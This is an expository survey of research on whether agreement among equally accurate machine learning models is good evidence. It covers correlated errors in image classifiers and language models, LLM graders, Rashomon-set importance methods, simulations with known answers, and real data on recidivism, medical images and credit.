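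Calibration can fail when the new cases differ from the training cases. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on pictures in one style and tested them on pictures in four. For many combinations of training and test style, the rate at which two networks disagreed stayed close to their error rate. Among networks pretrained on a large general image collection, the exceptions were those trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

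Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the method is circular. Checking whether the runs are calibrated on new data requires the correct answers for those data, and an analyst who has those answers could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this point in their caveats, but think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

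Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on images like those in training, and it was worse overall on images from another source. Yet test error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The method may therefore work better in practice than the theorem can explain, but a hospital that used it for a new kind of patient would have no guarantee that it would work.

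### How often different models make the same mistakes

An earlier paper, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), measured shared errors among 66 image classifiers of various designs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if they had erred independently. All 66 were wrong on 4.7% of the images. If every classifier had the average accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement would mean a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, and the 66 classifiers would count as fewer than two independent ones.

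A less accurate model might still be useful if it were right where a more accurate one was wrong. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that this seldom happened on ImageNet. The share of images that only the less accurate classifier got right was below 9% in every pair, and below 5% in 76% of pairs.

More recent measurements show that language models make correlated errors. These models are not a Rashomon set in the strict sense, since they differ in accuracy and their developers use different, though probably overlapping, training data. Those differences might be expected to make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions.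 When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the 71-model leaderboard, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even models that err independently would choose the same wrong option more often than if they picked at random. And if the answer key is wrong, models that all give the right answer will be counted as sharing a mistake.

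Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, matched more often. More accurate models shared more of their errors even when they differed in both respects. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

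The measure corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. By this measure, language models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. An analyst who keeps only the most accurate models may therefore also be selecting models that share their remaining errors.

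Shared errors can inflate the scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied Kish's formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would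 have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Unanimity was still informative. The majority answer was right 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed, and 63.1% of the time when they did not. But it was much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Some sentence pairs are harder than others, which would make even unrelated models err together, so Kohli simulated independent voting with difficulty taken into account. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the simulated accuracy and the real one. (Some of the pairs are ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with the majority of people may have a defensible reading.)

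Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's data, the three pairs with the highest correlations each combined models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lowering the correlation may have little effect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

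p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time with no correlation, 3.3% with a correlation of 0.26 and 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36.

Those two correlations come from an experiment with 15 language models, in which Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing a model with a less correlated one does little to reduce shared errors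 if the second model makes more errors overall.

Two other studies from 2026 also found that models often agree on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) asked models the same question 50 times, which resembles retraining with new seeds. In one set of results on graduate-level science questions, the repeated answers were highly consistent 77% of the time, and 48% of those consistent results were wrong.

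### When every model is wrong at once

The effective number depends only on correlations between pairs of models. A claim of unanimity concerns all the models together, and pairs can't settle how often they all fail. Suppose three models answer four questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong, first case | Models that are wrong, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
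| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both cases each model is wrong on two questions, and any two models are both wrong on exactly one, as we would expect if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero. Yet all three models are wrong together on none of the questions in the first case and a quarter of them in the second.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved this point in general and measured its effect with 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and Chen's 95% interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, but even its lower end is above the prediction. Chen attributes the excess to causes that affect all the models at once.

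Unanimity can therefore be weaker evidence than the effective number of models suggests. In the earlier example, each model shows a finding with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it isn't. Suppose that half the time all 1,000 models copy a single result, and the rest of the time they are independent. The correlation is 0.5, so the formula gives an effective number of two, and two independent reports would multiply the odds that the finding is real by 16. But 1,000 independent models would almost never be unanimous. If all 1,000 show the finding, they have almost certainly copied one result, and the odds rise only by a factor of 4.

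### Errors in predictions and errors in findings

All these studies measure errors on individual cases, where the correct answers are known. A finding such as "risk rises with age" is a single claim about a whole dataset, so we can't calculate from one dataset how often models are wrong together about such findings. We can't infer it from correlated predictions either, because models that make similar predictions can still use different inputs.

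How independent the models' evidence is depends on how the finding could be false. Networks trained with different random seeds give nearly independent evidence that a finding isn't due to an unlucky seed, but they count as only one piece of evidence against an unrecorded confounder, because they were all trained on the same data.

Models trained on the same data can usually make both shared and independent errors. Suppose every model would show an effect if it were real, and there is a 15% chance that the data contain a flaw that would make every model show the effect even if it weren't. Without such a flaw, each model has a 6% chance of showing a false effect by accident, independently of the others. One model showing the effect multiplies the odds that it is real by about 5. Five models that all show it multiply the original odds by about 6.7, and 1,000 models do the same, because a flaw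 in the data would make all of them agree no matter how many there were.

### Agreement without new evidence

Analysts can also make models agree after training. In 2023, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein proposed a way to do this using recorded outcomes. If two models predict clearly different average risks for the same group of people, at least one is wrong about that group, and analysts can check the outcomes to find out which.

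Suppose one network predicts an average risk of 30% for a group of patients, another predicts 50%, and 45% of the group returned. Adding 15 percentage points to the first network's predictions for these patients corrects its average and lowers its mean squared error on them by 0.15², or 0.0225. The networks now differ by five points instead of 20. The analyst then looks for another group where two models disagree and repeats the process. If the analyst accepts only corrections that reduce the error by at least a set amount, the process must end, because the error can't fall below zero.

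Haghighat and colleagues build on this method by moving the worse model's predictions partly toward the outcomes and partly toward the original average of all the models. They tested it on four datasets, each with 25 accurate models, including logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks. The share of cases on which two models' predicted risks differed by more than five points fell by 90.5% to 99.8%. The accuracy of the models' average prediction changed by between −0.7% and 2.6%.

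The outcomes used to correct the models are evidence, and they can expose a model's mistakes. But all 25 models are corrected against the same outcomes, so their later agreement does not amount to 25 independent confirmations. Anyone who wants to use agreement as evidence should measure it before reconciling the models.

Training for consistency can also make shared errors harder to detect. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with their opposites. If two models accept both claims in a pair, they share an error that can be detected without an answer key. But if a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, its answers look as consistent as correct ones. Classifiers trained on both claims in each pair often made this second kind of error.

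Averaging is a simpler way to produce agreement. If a patient's predicted risk has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across networks trained with different seeds, the average of 100 networks has a standard deviation of one point. Two teams that each average 100 networks will therefore get almost the same answer from the same data, even if the individual networks often conflict. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, studied such averages as a way to decide which predictions a human expert should review. Averages of models from the Rashomon set let fewer wrong predictions through without review than single models did. But Banerjee and colleagues warn that models can agree and still be "jointly wrong".

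Low loss can also force agreement, as Marx and colleagues' limit on discrepancy showed for yes-or-no predictions. A similar limit holds for predicted risks. Let f₁ and f₂ be two models, let f̄ be the average of their predictions, and let L be the mean squared error. Then

mean of (f₁ − f₂)² = 2[L(f₁) − L(f̄)] + 2[L(f₂) − L(f̄)]

If the model class includes f̄, and both models are within ε of the lowest loss in the class, neither bracket can exceed ε. The mean squared difference between the models is then at most 4ε. With ε at 0.001, the root-mean-square difference between their predicted risks is at most about six percentage points. This bound holds for any two training runs that reach this level of loss, whatever seeds or algorithms they used.

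This calculation holds even if the recorded outcomes are wrong, as when the hospital's records leave out returns to other hospitals.

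## Simulations in which the right answer is known

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the data-generating process, so they know which inputs matter and can draw as many datasets as they need. They can therefore count how often a finding shared by the good models is true, which is impossible with one real dataset. They can also check the containment assumption by looking for the right model in the Rashomon set.

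### The Rashomon importance distribution

Model class reliance, the range of an input's importance across all good models, can change a great deal from one sample to the next. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from 124 simulated cases. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured importance as the increase in loss when an input is scrambled, so 0 means that the input doesn't matter. The second input's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one bootstrap sample, so some good trees didn't rely on it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where every good tree did. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that swapping even one observation can change an importance estimate.

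Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine the search for all good models with resampling:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the data.
2. List every tree in its Rashomon set, using TreeFARMS.
3. Measure how much each of these trees relies on the input.
4. For every possible importance k, record the share of the trees whose reliance is at most k.
5. Repeat with many bootstrap samples and average the shares.

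RID(k) = (1/B) Σ_b (share of good trees in sample b with reliance at most k)

B is the number of bootstrap samples. The result, the Rashomon importance distribution (RID), gives each bootstrap sample equal weight, however many good trees it has. Suppose three samples have 10, 100 and 10,000 good trees, and the input matters in 100%, 80% and 30% of them, respectively. RID averages these percentages, so the estimated probability that the input matters is 70%. Pooling all the trees would give about 31%, because nearly all of them come from the third sample.

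With 738 bootstrap samples, any value of RID is within 0.05 of what unlimited resampling would give, with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers only resampling from the same data. To connect RID to the process that generated the data, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models which match the process closely in loss also match it closely in importance. This assumption serves much the same purpose as the containment assumption. They prove that their assumption holds for linear models if the process is linear and the data are unlimited.

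### Finding the relevant inputs

Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four simulated processes with a yes-or-no outcome:

| Process | The outcome is "yes" if | Relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | −2 sin(X₁) + max(X₂, 0) + X₃ + exp(−X₄) + noise ≥ 2.048 | 4 of 10 |
| Friedman | 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + noise ≥ 15 | 5 of 6 |
| Monk 1 | X₁ = X₂, or X₅ = 1 | 3 of 6 |
| Monk 3 | X₅ = 3 and X₄ = 1, or X₅ ≠ 4 and X₂ ≠ 3 (with 5% label noise) | 3 of 6 |

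Donnelly and colleagues compared RID with more than a dozen other ways of measuring importance, including simple correlations, boosted trees, the single best small tree, and the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. Most of these methods use one fitted model and did poorly when fitted once, so they refitted them on 500 bootstrap samples and used each input's median importance. If a process had six irrelevant inputs, they labelled the six that a method ranked lowest as irrelevant and counted the mistakes.

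RID and four of the competing methods sorted all 28 inputs correctly. Three of those four used random forests, and the fourth used the good trees from the original sample without resampling. This task therefore did not require searching the whole Rashomon set. It was also easier than a real task because the experimenters knew how many inputs to reject.

In a harder test, each method used one training dataset to produce an interval for the importance of each input. Donnelly and colleagues then drew 500 new datasets, computed how much the true rule relied on each input, and counted how often that value fell inside the interval. RID's intervals contained it 95% of the time. Every other method had at least one input for which its interval almost never contained the value. RID's intervals were about as wide as the others, so width doesn't explain their better coverage.

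The nearest rival shows what resampling adds, because it uses the same kind of Rashomon set but only for the original sample. The ranges below cover three choices of tolerance:

| Process | RID | Good trees from the original sample only |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | 90.4–90.6% | 83.4–89.6% |
| Friedman | 87.2–88.8% | 60.5–75.6% |
| Monk 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Monk 3 | 99.4–99.9% | 75.3–79.2% |

The two methods tie on Monk 1, which has no noise. In the other three processes, the good trees from one sample agreed partly because of chance features of that sample. Donnelly and colleagues confirmed this by drawing 50 datasets from each process. For each noisy process, model class reliance gave at least one relevant input ranges that did not overlap between two of the datasets. Two researchers with different samples could therefore each have reported what all their good models agreed on and contradicted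 each other. RID's intervals always overlapped across datasets.

RID did well on Chen's process even though the class contained no perfect model, since no small tree can exactly reproduce the sine and exponential in Chen's rule. But the inputs in Chen's and Friedman's processes are unrelated to each other, so neither process includes surrogates like inputs 12 and 17 in Breiman's hepatitis data.

### When a variable is missing

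RID assumes that the data include every important variable. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. Their method, UNIVERSE, bounds how important a recorded variable would be if any missing variables were known.

Suppose the outcome depends only on age for 70% of patients and only on blood pressure for the other 30%, but nobody recorded which group each patient belongs to. Suppose also that the two rules give different predictions for 40% of the patients in each group. The age rule is then wrong for 12% of all patients (40% of the second group), and the blood-pressure rule is wrong for 28% (40% of the first). With a tolerance of one percentage point, the Rashomon set would contain the age rule but not the blood-pressure rule, even though blood pressure decides the outcome for 30% of patients. If the analyst accepts any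 model with an error of up to 28%, the set contains both rules.

To use UNIVERSE, the analyst states the highest error that any of the hidden groups' rules could have on all the recorded data. If the model class includes those rules, a Rashomon set with that error limit contains them all. The analyst finds the lowest and highest importance in the set and widens this range to allow for sampling error. The analyst must also supply a final correction to allow for differences in a rule's importance between groups.

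To test this on realistic data with a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues took four real datasets, on reoffending, students dropping out, credit and wine, and split each into two halves. They fitted a small decision tree to the first half, then another to the second half using different inputs. They replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions, merged the halves, and removed the record of which half each case came from, so the data lacked an important variable. They drew 100 samples of each size, with sizes ranging from 100 to 500,000 cases.

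The bounds were meant to contain the true importance at least 80% of the time, and they did so for all four datasets. The corrections for sampling error and for TreeFARMS's penalty on leaves were each necessary. With neither, the Rashomon set often left out one of the two trees, even in very large samples.

These results confirm the theorem, but they are little evidence of how well the method would work in practice. Donnelly and colleagues gave it the true error limit and the true difference between groups, and the model class contained both hidden trees by design. A real analyst would have to guess the limit and the difference, and could not be sure that the model class contained the true models.

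The method may be more useful for measuring how fragile an agreement is. In the real credit data, every near-optimal tree relied on a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies. The best tree had an error of 29%. Under the most favourable assumption about group differences, the lower bound on the score's importance reached zero once the error limit rose to 32%. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the score, but the calculation shows only that such a feature could exist.

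A model class can also be wrong even if every variable is in the data. Fisher and colleagues simulated this case by giving the analyst a model class that did not contain the true process. The range of importance across the good models captured the true importance more reliably than an interval around the best model alone. But errors from the wrong class generally grew with sample size, because both methods' intervals narrowed around a biased answer.

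### Listing every way to group treatments

Experimenters often test treatments that combine several factors, such as two drugs at several doses each. Some combinations may have the same effect, and a model can be a way of sorting them into groups with equal average outcomes. Venkateswaran, Sankar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustly Estimating Heterogeneity in Factorial Data Using Rashomon Partitions*, list all the groupings that fit nearly as well as the best. They score each grouping by its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data and some starting assumptions. The starting assumptions favour fewer groups. The Rashomon partition set is then

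{ groupings Π : P(Π | data) ≥ (1 − τ) × P(best grouping | data) }

With τ at 0.2, a grouping qualifies if it is at least 80% as probable as the best one. Rules exclude groupings that would require a coincidence, such as a high dose of an antibiotic with a low dose of a painkiller having exactly the same effect as the reverse. Each grouping appears only once, whereas many different decision trees can express the same decision rule.

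In one simulation, four factors could each be on or off, giving 16 combinations. Five of these had average outcomes between 4.3 and 4.5, and the other 11 averaged 0. The task was to find the best combination. The lasso picked it in about half of 100 simulated datasets. The Rashomon partition set included it about 90% of the time at a tolerance of roughly 0.04, and almost always at larger tolerances.

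This comparison favours the set, because the lasso had to give one answer while the set could contain several. With 30 cases per combination, the difference between the best and second-best averages has a standard error of about 0.29, nearly six times the true difference of 0.05, so no method could reliably tell them apart. The simulation tested whether the set would contain the right answer when the data could not single it out, and it did.

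Venkateswaran and colleagues found the same in a simulation of two drugs at four doses each, where the Rashomon set always included the true grouping. The average grouping in the set predicted outcomes about as well as the lasso, but was better at identifying which combinations worked best. As the data grew, the set shrank to a few very good groupings. However, the limit on error was generous, at one and a half times the lasso's error with the smallest samples, and the true grouping was among the candidates.

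They also checked whether sampling could replace a full list. A causal forest, which averages many randomly grown trees to estimate how a treatment's effect varies, produced about ten permissible groupings per 100 trees. At the two strictest tolerances, none of the forest's trees was in the Rashomon partition set. At the loosest, where the set had about 824 groupings, the forest found 1.25% of them. Agreement among a forest's trees is therefore weak evidence of agreement among all the good groupings. These results don't count against the forest's effect estimates, because causal forests are built to estimate effects, not to list explanations.

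A complete list of the models within the tolerance still leaves out those just outside it. Thousands of slightly worse models can together be more probable than the few best ones. If the listed models hold 30% of the total probability and all agree, the other 70% may still support the opposite conclusion. Fan, Pan and McCormick (2026), in *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs*, measured the effect of this omission in simulations with 12 and 36 treatment combinations. They compared estimates from the Rashomon partition set with estimates from all possible groupings of the combinations. They listed every grouping for the smaller design and drew about a million samples for the larger one. Estimates from the set alone understated the uncertainty. Using the set as a starting point for a wider random search removed most of the error.

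Fan and colleagues then applied both methods to real data on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide. The 2,435 groupings in the Rashomon partition set suggested that telomeres get longer with age in White people and that Black men have longer telomeres than Black women. The wider search revised both findings, and Fan and colleagues think they were probably artefacts of looking only at the best groupings. Nobody knows the true answer here, so the comparison shows only that the findings depended on the cut-off. In a second dataset, on charitable donations, the 123 groupings in the set gave nearly the same results as the wider search.

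### Noise and random training

Experimenters can also change one property of the data and see how the Rashomon set changes. Apicella and colleagues report that in 2023 Lesia Semenova and colleagues varied the amount of noise and found that more noise tends to enlarge the set.

Some of this growth follows from arithmetic. If an experimenter flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability q, a model with error rate e on the original outcomes has an expected error rate of

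q + (1 − 2q)e

on the noisy ones. Two models with error rates of 5% and 8% differ by three points. After the experimenter flips 20% of the outcomes, their error rates are 23% and 24.8%, and the gap is 1.8 points. A tolerance of two points would now admit the second model. If that model contradicts the others, unanimity is gone, even though the relationship between the inputs and the original outcome has not changed. Disagreement in noisy data is therefore weak evidence against a finding.

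In their experiments on randomness in training, Apicella and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same case, using four methods to estimate which inputs each network had relied on. On tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer of their most important inputs than networks that differed only in the order of the data or in dropout. On images, the source of randomness mattered less. An analyst who reruns training with a new data order but the same starting weights could therefore find more agreement about the inputs than one who also changes the starting weights.

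### Networks that learn mechanics

In physics, two models can look different and still be the same theory. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained networks on simulated mechanical systems to see whether different random seeds lead to the same theory. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations that suit such a test. The Hamiltonian adds kinetic and potential energy, and the Lagrangian subtracts one from the other. For a weight on a spring, with position x and velocity y in suitable units, they are

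H = ½y² + ½x²

L = ½y² − ½x²

Each formulation has its own rule for turning its function into an acceleration, but both rules give −x, so data on the spring cannot be evidence for one over the other.

Each network learned a function of position and velocity for every system it was given. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicted the acceleration from a weighted sum of 172 terms, most of them built from the function's derivatives. The learned function could therefore be a Hamiltonian, a Lagrangian or something else.

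Fu and colleagues first trained 50 networks on single systems. The weights varied widely from seed to seed, but the main pattern in the weighted terms was strongly correlated across most pairs of networks, apart from some reversals of sign. They concluded that the networks had learned the same theory. But low loss may have forced much of this agreement, because the weighted terms add up to the predicted acceleration.

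In a larger experiment, Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on a growing list of systems, starting with the spring and adding a pendulum, a planet's orbit, a spring obeying special relativity, and two invented systems. They classified each network by fitting its function to a combination of kinetic and potential energy and checking whether the two terms had the same sign, as in a Hamiltonian, or opposite signs, as in a Lagrangian.

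With only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned something like a Hamiltonian. After the orbit and the later systems were added, most learned something like a Lagrangian instead. Fu and colleagues attribute the change to the data, which gave positions and velocities. A Lagrangian uses these directly, while a Hamiltonian requires momentum, which can be hard to write down for complicated systems.

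The early majority of more than 90% was not evidence that the Hamiltonian was the better theory, because both theories fit the simple systems. New kinds of data changed the majority, which training with more seeds on the old data could not have done. Some networks that had predicted the early systems well failed on later ones, which suggests that they had never learned a general theory. Others failed early but improved after training on more systems.

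The final preference for the Lagrangian was clear for a double pendulum, where the learned terms matched the Lagrangian with an R² of 0.97 (1 is a perfect match) and the Hamiltonian with 0.73. But for the relativistic spring, they matched both almost equally well (0.9999 and 0.9995). The terms a network used also depended on the order of its training. Networks that began with the spring kept using terms based on position, while networks that began with harder systems relied more on other terms.

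### Choices the designer makes

The share of a method's findings that are true depends on the share of candidates that are true, which the designer of a simulation chooses. In the four processes that Donnelly and colleagues used to test RID, 15 of the 28 inputs were relevant. If a method flags 95% of relevant inputs and 5% of irrelevant ones, about 96% of the inputs it flags in that mix are relevant. If a geneticist applies the same method to 10,000 genes of which 100 matter, it flags 95 of those and 495 others, so only about 16% of its findings are true.

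Designers also tend to give the analyst a model class that contains the right answer, which a researcher with real data cannot be sure of having. The true grouping was always among the candidates for the Rashomon partition set, and the hidden trees were always in the class that UNIVERSE searched. Fu and colleagues included the terms of both the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian in their list of 172 terms.

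Most of these simulations have no confounding either, but it is easy to add. If an experimenter generated data from the earlier example with the unrecorded cause U, the good models would agree on a false effect in almost every large sample. Agreement could therefore be right 95% of the time or never, depending on how many of the simulated datasets include such a U. Nobody knows what share of real datasets have one.

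## What near-equal models agree and disagree on in real data

Researchers can check a finding such as "risk rises with age" against a known answer in a simulation, but not with real data. When two equally accurate models disagree about whether age matters, accuracy alone cannot settle the question, and agreement among all the models does not show whether they are right. Predictions about individual people are easier to check, because the records show who was ill or who went back to prison.

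### Predictions about people

Three studies counted the cases on which near-equal models conflict. Marx and colleagues (2020) used American records of rearrests and missed court dates. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) used five kinds of medical image. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tried to predict whether people leaving prison in Catalonia would return to prison within five years.

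| Data | Models compared | Tolerance | Cases with conflicting predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight US datasets on rearrest and missed court dates | Every linear classifier within the tolerance | 1 percentage point of error | 4% to 53% |
| Five kinds of medical image | 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of image type and network design | Error rate not statistically distinguishable from the best | 1.2% to 50% |
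| 1,881 people who left Catalan prisons in 2019 | 78 scoring systems | 1 percentage point of error | About 30% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Marx and colleagues searched for any linear classifier that could change a person's prediction, while the other two studies counted conflicts only among the models they had found. Marx and colleagues also counted conflicts on the training data, whereas the Catalan figure comes from people released later.

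The best linear classifier for predicting rearrest among people scored by COMPAS was wrong about 33% of the time. Under Marx and colleagues' limit on discrepancy, a rival whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best classifier's could have changed up to 66% of its predictions. The actual discrepancy was 17%, and 15% among people held out of the fitting, so the conflict was not limited to the training data. Another rival had the same error rate and almost the same predictions as the best classifier, but its coefficient for being 25 or younger was 10.3 instead of 0.5.

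In the data on violent rearrest, the choice of classifier could change the prediction for 73% of African-American defendants, compared with 37% of white defendants. When Marx and colleagues looked for classifiers that were also about equally accurate for African-American and other defendants, they still had 102 to choose from.

Singh and Castillo found more agreement. Catalan prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 facts about a prisoner, such as education and age at first crime. Singh and Castillo used the same facts to build simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points and predict a return to prison if the total reaches a threshold. Two of their 78 systems, picked at random, gave the same prediction for 91% of people, although the points for each fact varied widely between systems. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the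 threshold.

They also worked out how much a group of models with a given error rate could disagree. If each system was wrong about 35% of people, the average for the systems they started from, two systems chosen at random could have disagreed on 46% of people. The systems disagreed on only 9%, which would put the correlation between their errors at about 0.8. By Kish's formula, the 78 systems would then count as little more than one independent system.

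One of their tests also shows how often unanimous predictions were right. It used a cautious rule that predicts a return to prison only if all 78 systems do. The rule flagged 69% of the people who went back and 28% of those who did not. Only 29% of everyone released went back, so a unanimous prediction raised the chance of a return from 29% to about 50%. Singh and Castillo had fitted the systems to give equal weight to errors about people who returned and people who did not, so a flag did not have to mean that a return was more likely than not.

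The medical networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. With one design, the 50 networks gave conflicting answers on 1.2% of blood-cell images, and with another, they did so on half of the breast ultrasounds. The networks tended to agree on the images that most of them got right, but they consistently gave the same wrong answer on some images, so looking for disagreement could not reveal those errors.

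The researchers compared a network design with 5.3 million weights to a related one with 19.5 million. The large networks disagreed on some images that every small network had got wrong, which exposed those shared errors. On breast ultrasounds, average accuracy rose from 85% to 89% with the larger design, and the share of images with unanimous answers rose by 13 percentage points. On X-rays, neither figure changed much, but about 5% of the images gained or lost unanimity. Whether a patient got a unanimous answer therefore depended partly on the design that all 50 networks shared.

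### Which inputs the models rely on

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin and colleagues compared the inputs that seven kinds of model use to predict whether a person will default on a loan. The data, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining complex models, contain 23 facts about each person's credit history. Average test accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for an additive model, which adds up separate risk scores. Accuracy also varied by about two points from one test sample to another, so most of the models were hard to tell apart by accuracy.

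They then measured how much four of the models relied on three of the inputs, where 1.00 means no reliance.

| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
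| Additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Each input is the most important of the three in at least one model and makes almost no difference in another. The standard errors are 0.02 or less, so how the researchers split the data does not explain these differences. These three inputs fit well with Hoadley's joking "theorem" that if one accurate model relies on an input, another model can be accurate without it.

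The table shows the danger of comparing models from only one family. The boosted trees rely on an outside risk score, like the near-optimal trees in Donnelly and colleagues' credit data, but the logistic regression and the additive model hardly use it. The table doesn't show that a person's debts are irrelevant to default, because the additive model may rely on other measures of debt, which would be surrogates like inputs 12 and 17 in Breiman's hepatitis data.

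Fisher and colleagues found a case in which all the good models have something in common. To study what drives the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, they used the records of 3,373 defendants. They fitted flexible models, which predict a person's score from their similarity to other defendants, to 500 of the records and used the rest to measure how much the models relied on their inputs. They set the tolerance for a good model at 10% of the loss they had estimated for this kind of model.

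Across the good models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. These ranges don't overlap, so every good model relied more on the second group of inputs. The 95% bootstrap intervals, which account for sampling error, overlap slightly (1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96), so the difference is less certain than the ranges alone suggest.

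Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex have somewhere between no role and a modest role in the score. This conclusion doesn't explain what makes people reoffend, and it depends on the containment assumption. They had limited how flexible their models could be, and no model in the class, whatever its accuracy, could have a reliance above 3.61 on race and sex. If COMPAS relies on them more heavily than that, its reliance falls outside their range. Prior offences may also carry information about race if police arrest some groups more readily than others, and scrambling race leaves that information in place.

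### How well explanations match

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) compared explanations of individual predictions in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks on each of three tables of measurements (of beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 on news articles. The networks for each dataset differed only in their starting weights. The researchers kept those within five percentage points of the best accuracy, and the outputs of these networks were almost indistinguishable. They then compared feature attributions for pairs of networks, using only cases that both labelled the same way. In most comparisons, they found that the networks solved the task in very different ways.

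The explanation method can cause some disagreement of this kind. Several methods estimate an input's importance from a random sample of altered cases. Müller and colleagues found that the default sample in one popular software package was too small for many of their networks, so explaining the same network's prediction twice could give different results. They used larger samples to compare networks, but an analyst who kept the defaults could mistake this noise for disagreement between models.

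Allowing less accurate models into the set does not necessarily reduce agreement. On image data, Apicella and colleagues found that loosening the tolerance added more networks to the set but hardly changed how similar their explanations were.

Model family seems to matter more. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. The study compared the models only on test cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no prediction, about 68% of the total. For each case, SHAP, a popular attribution method, ranked the inputs by how much they contributed to each model's prediction. The correlation between two models' rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

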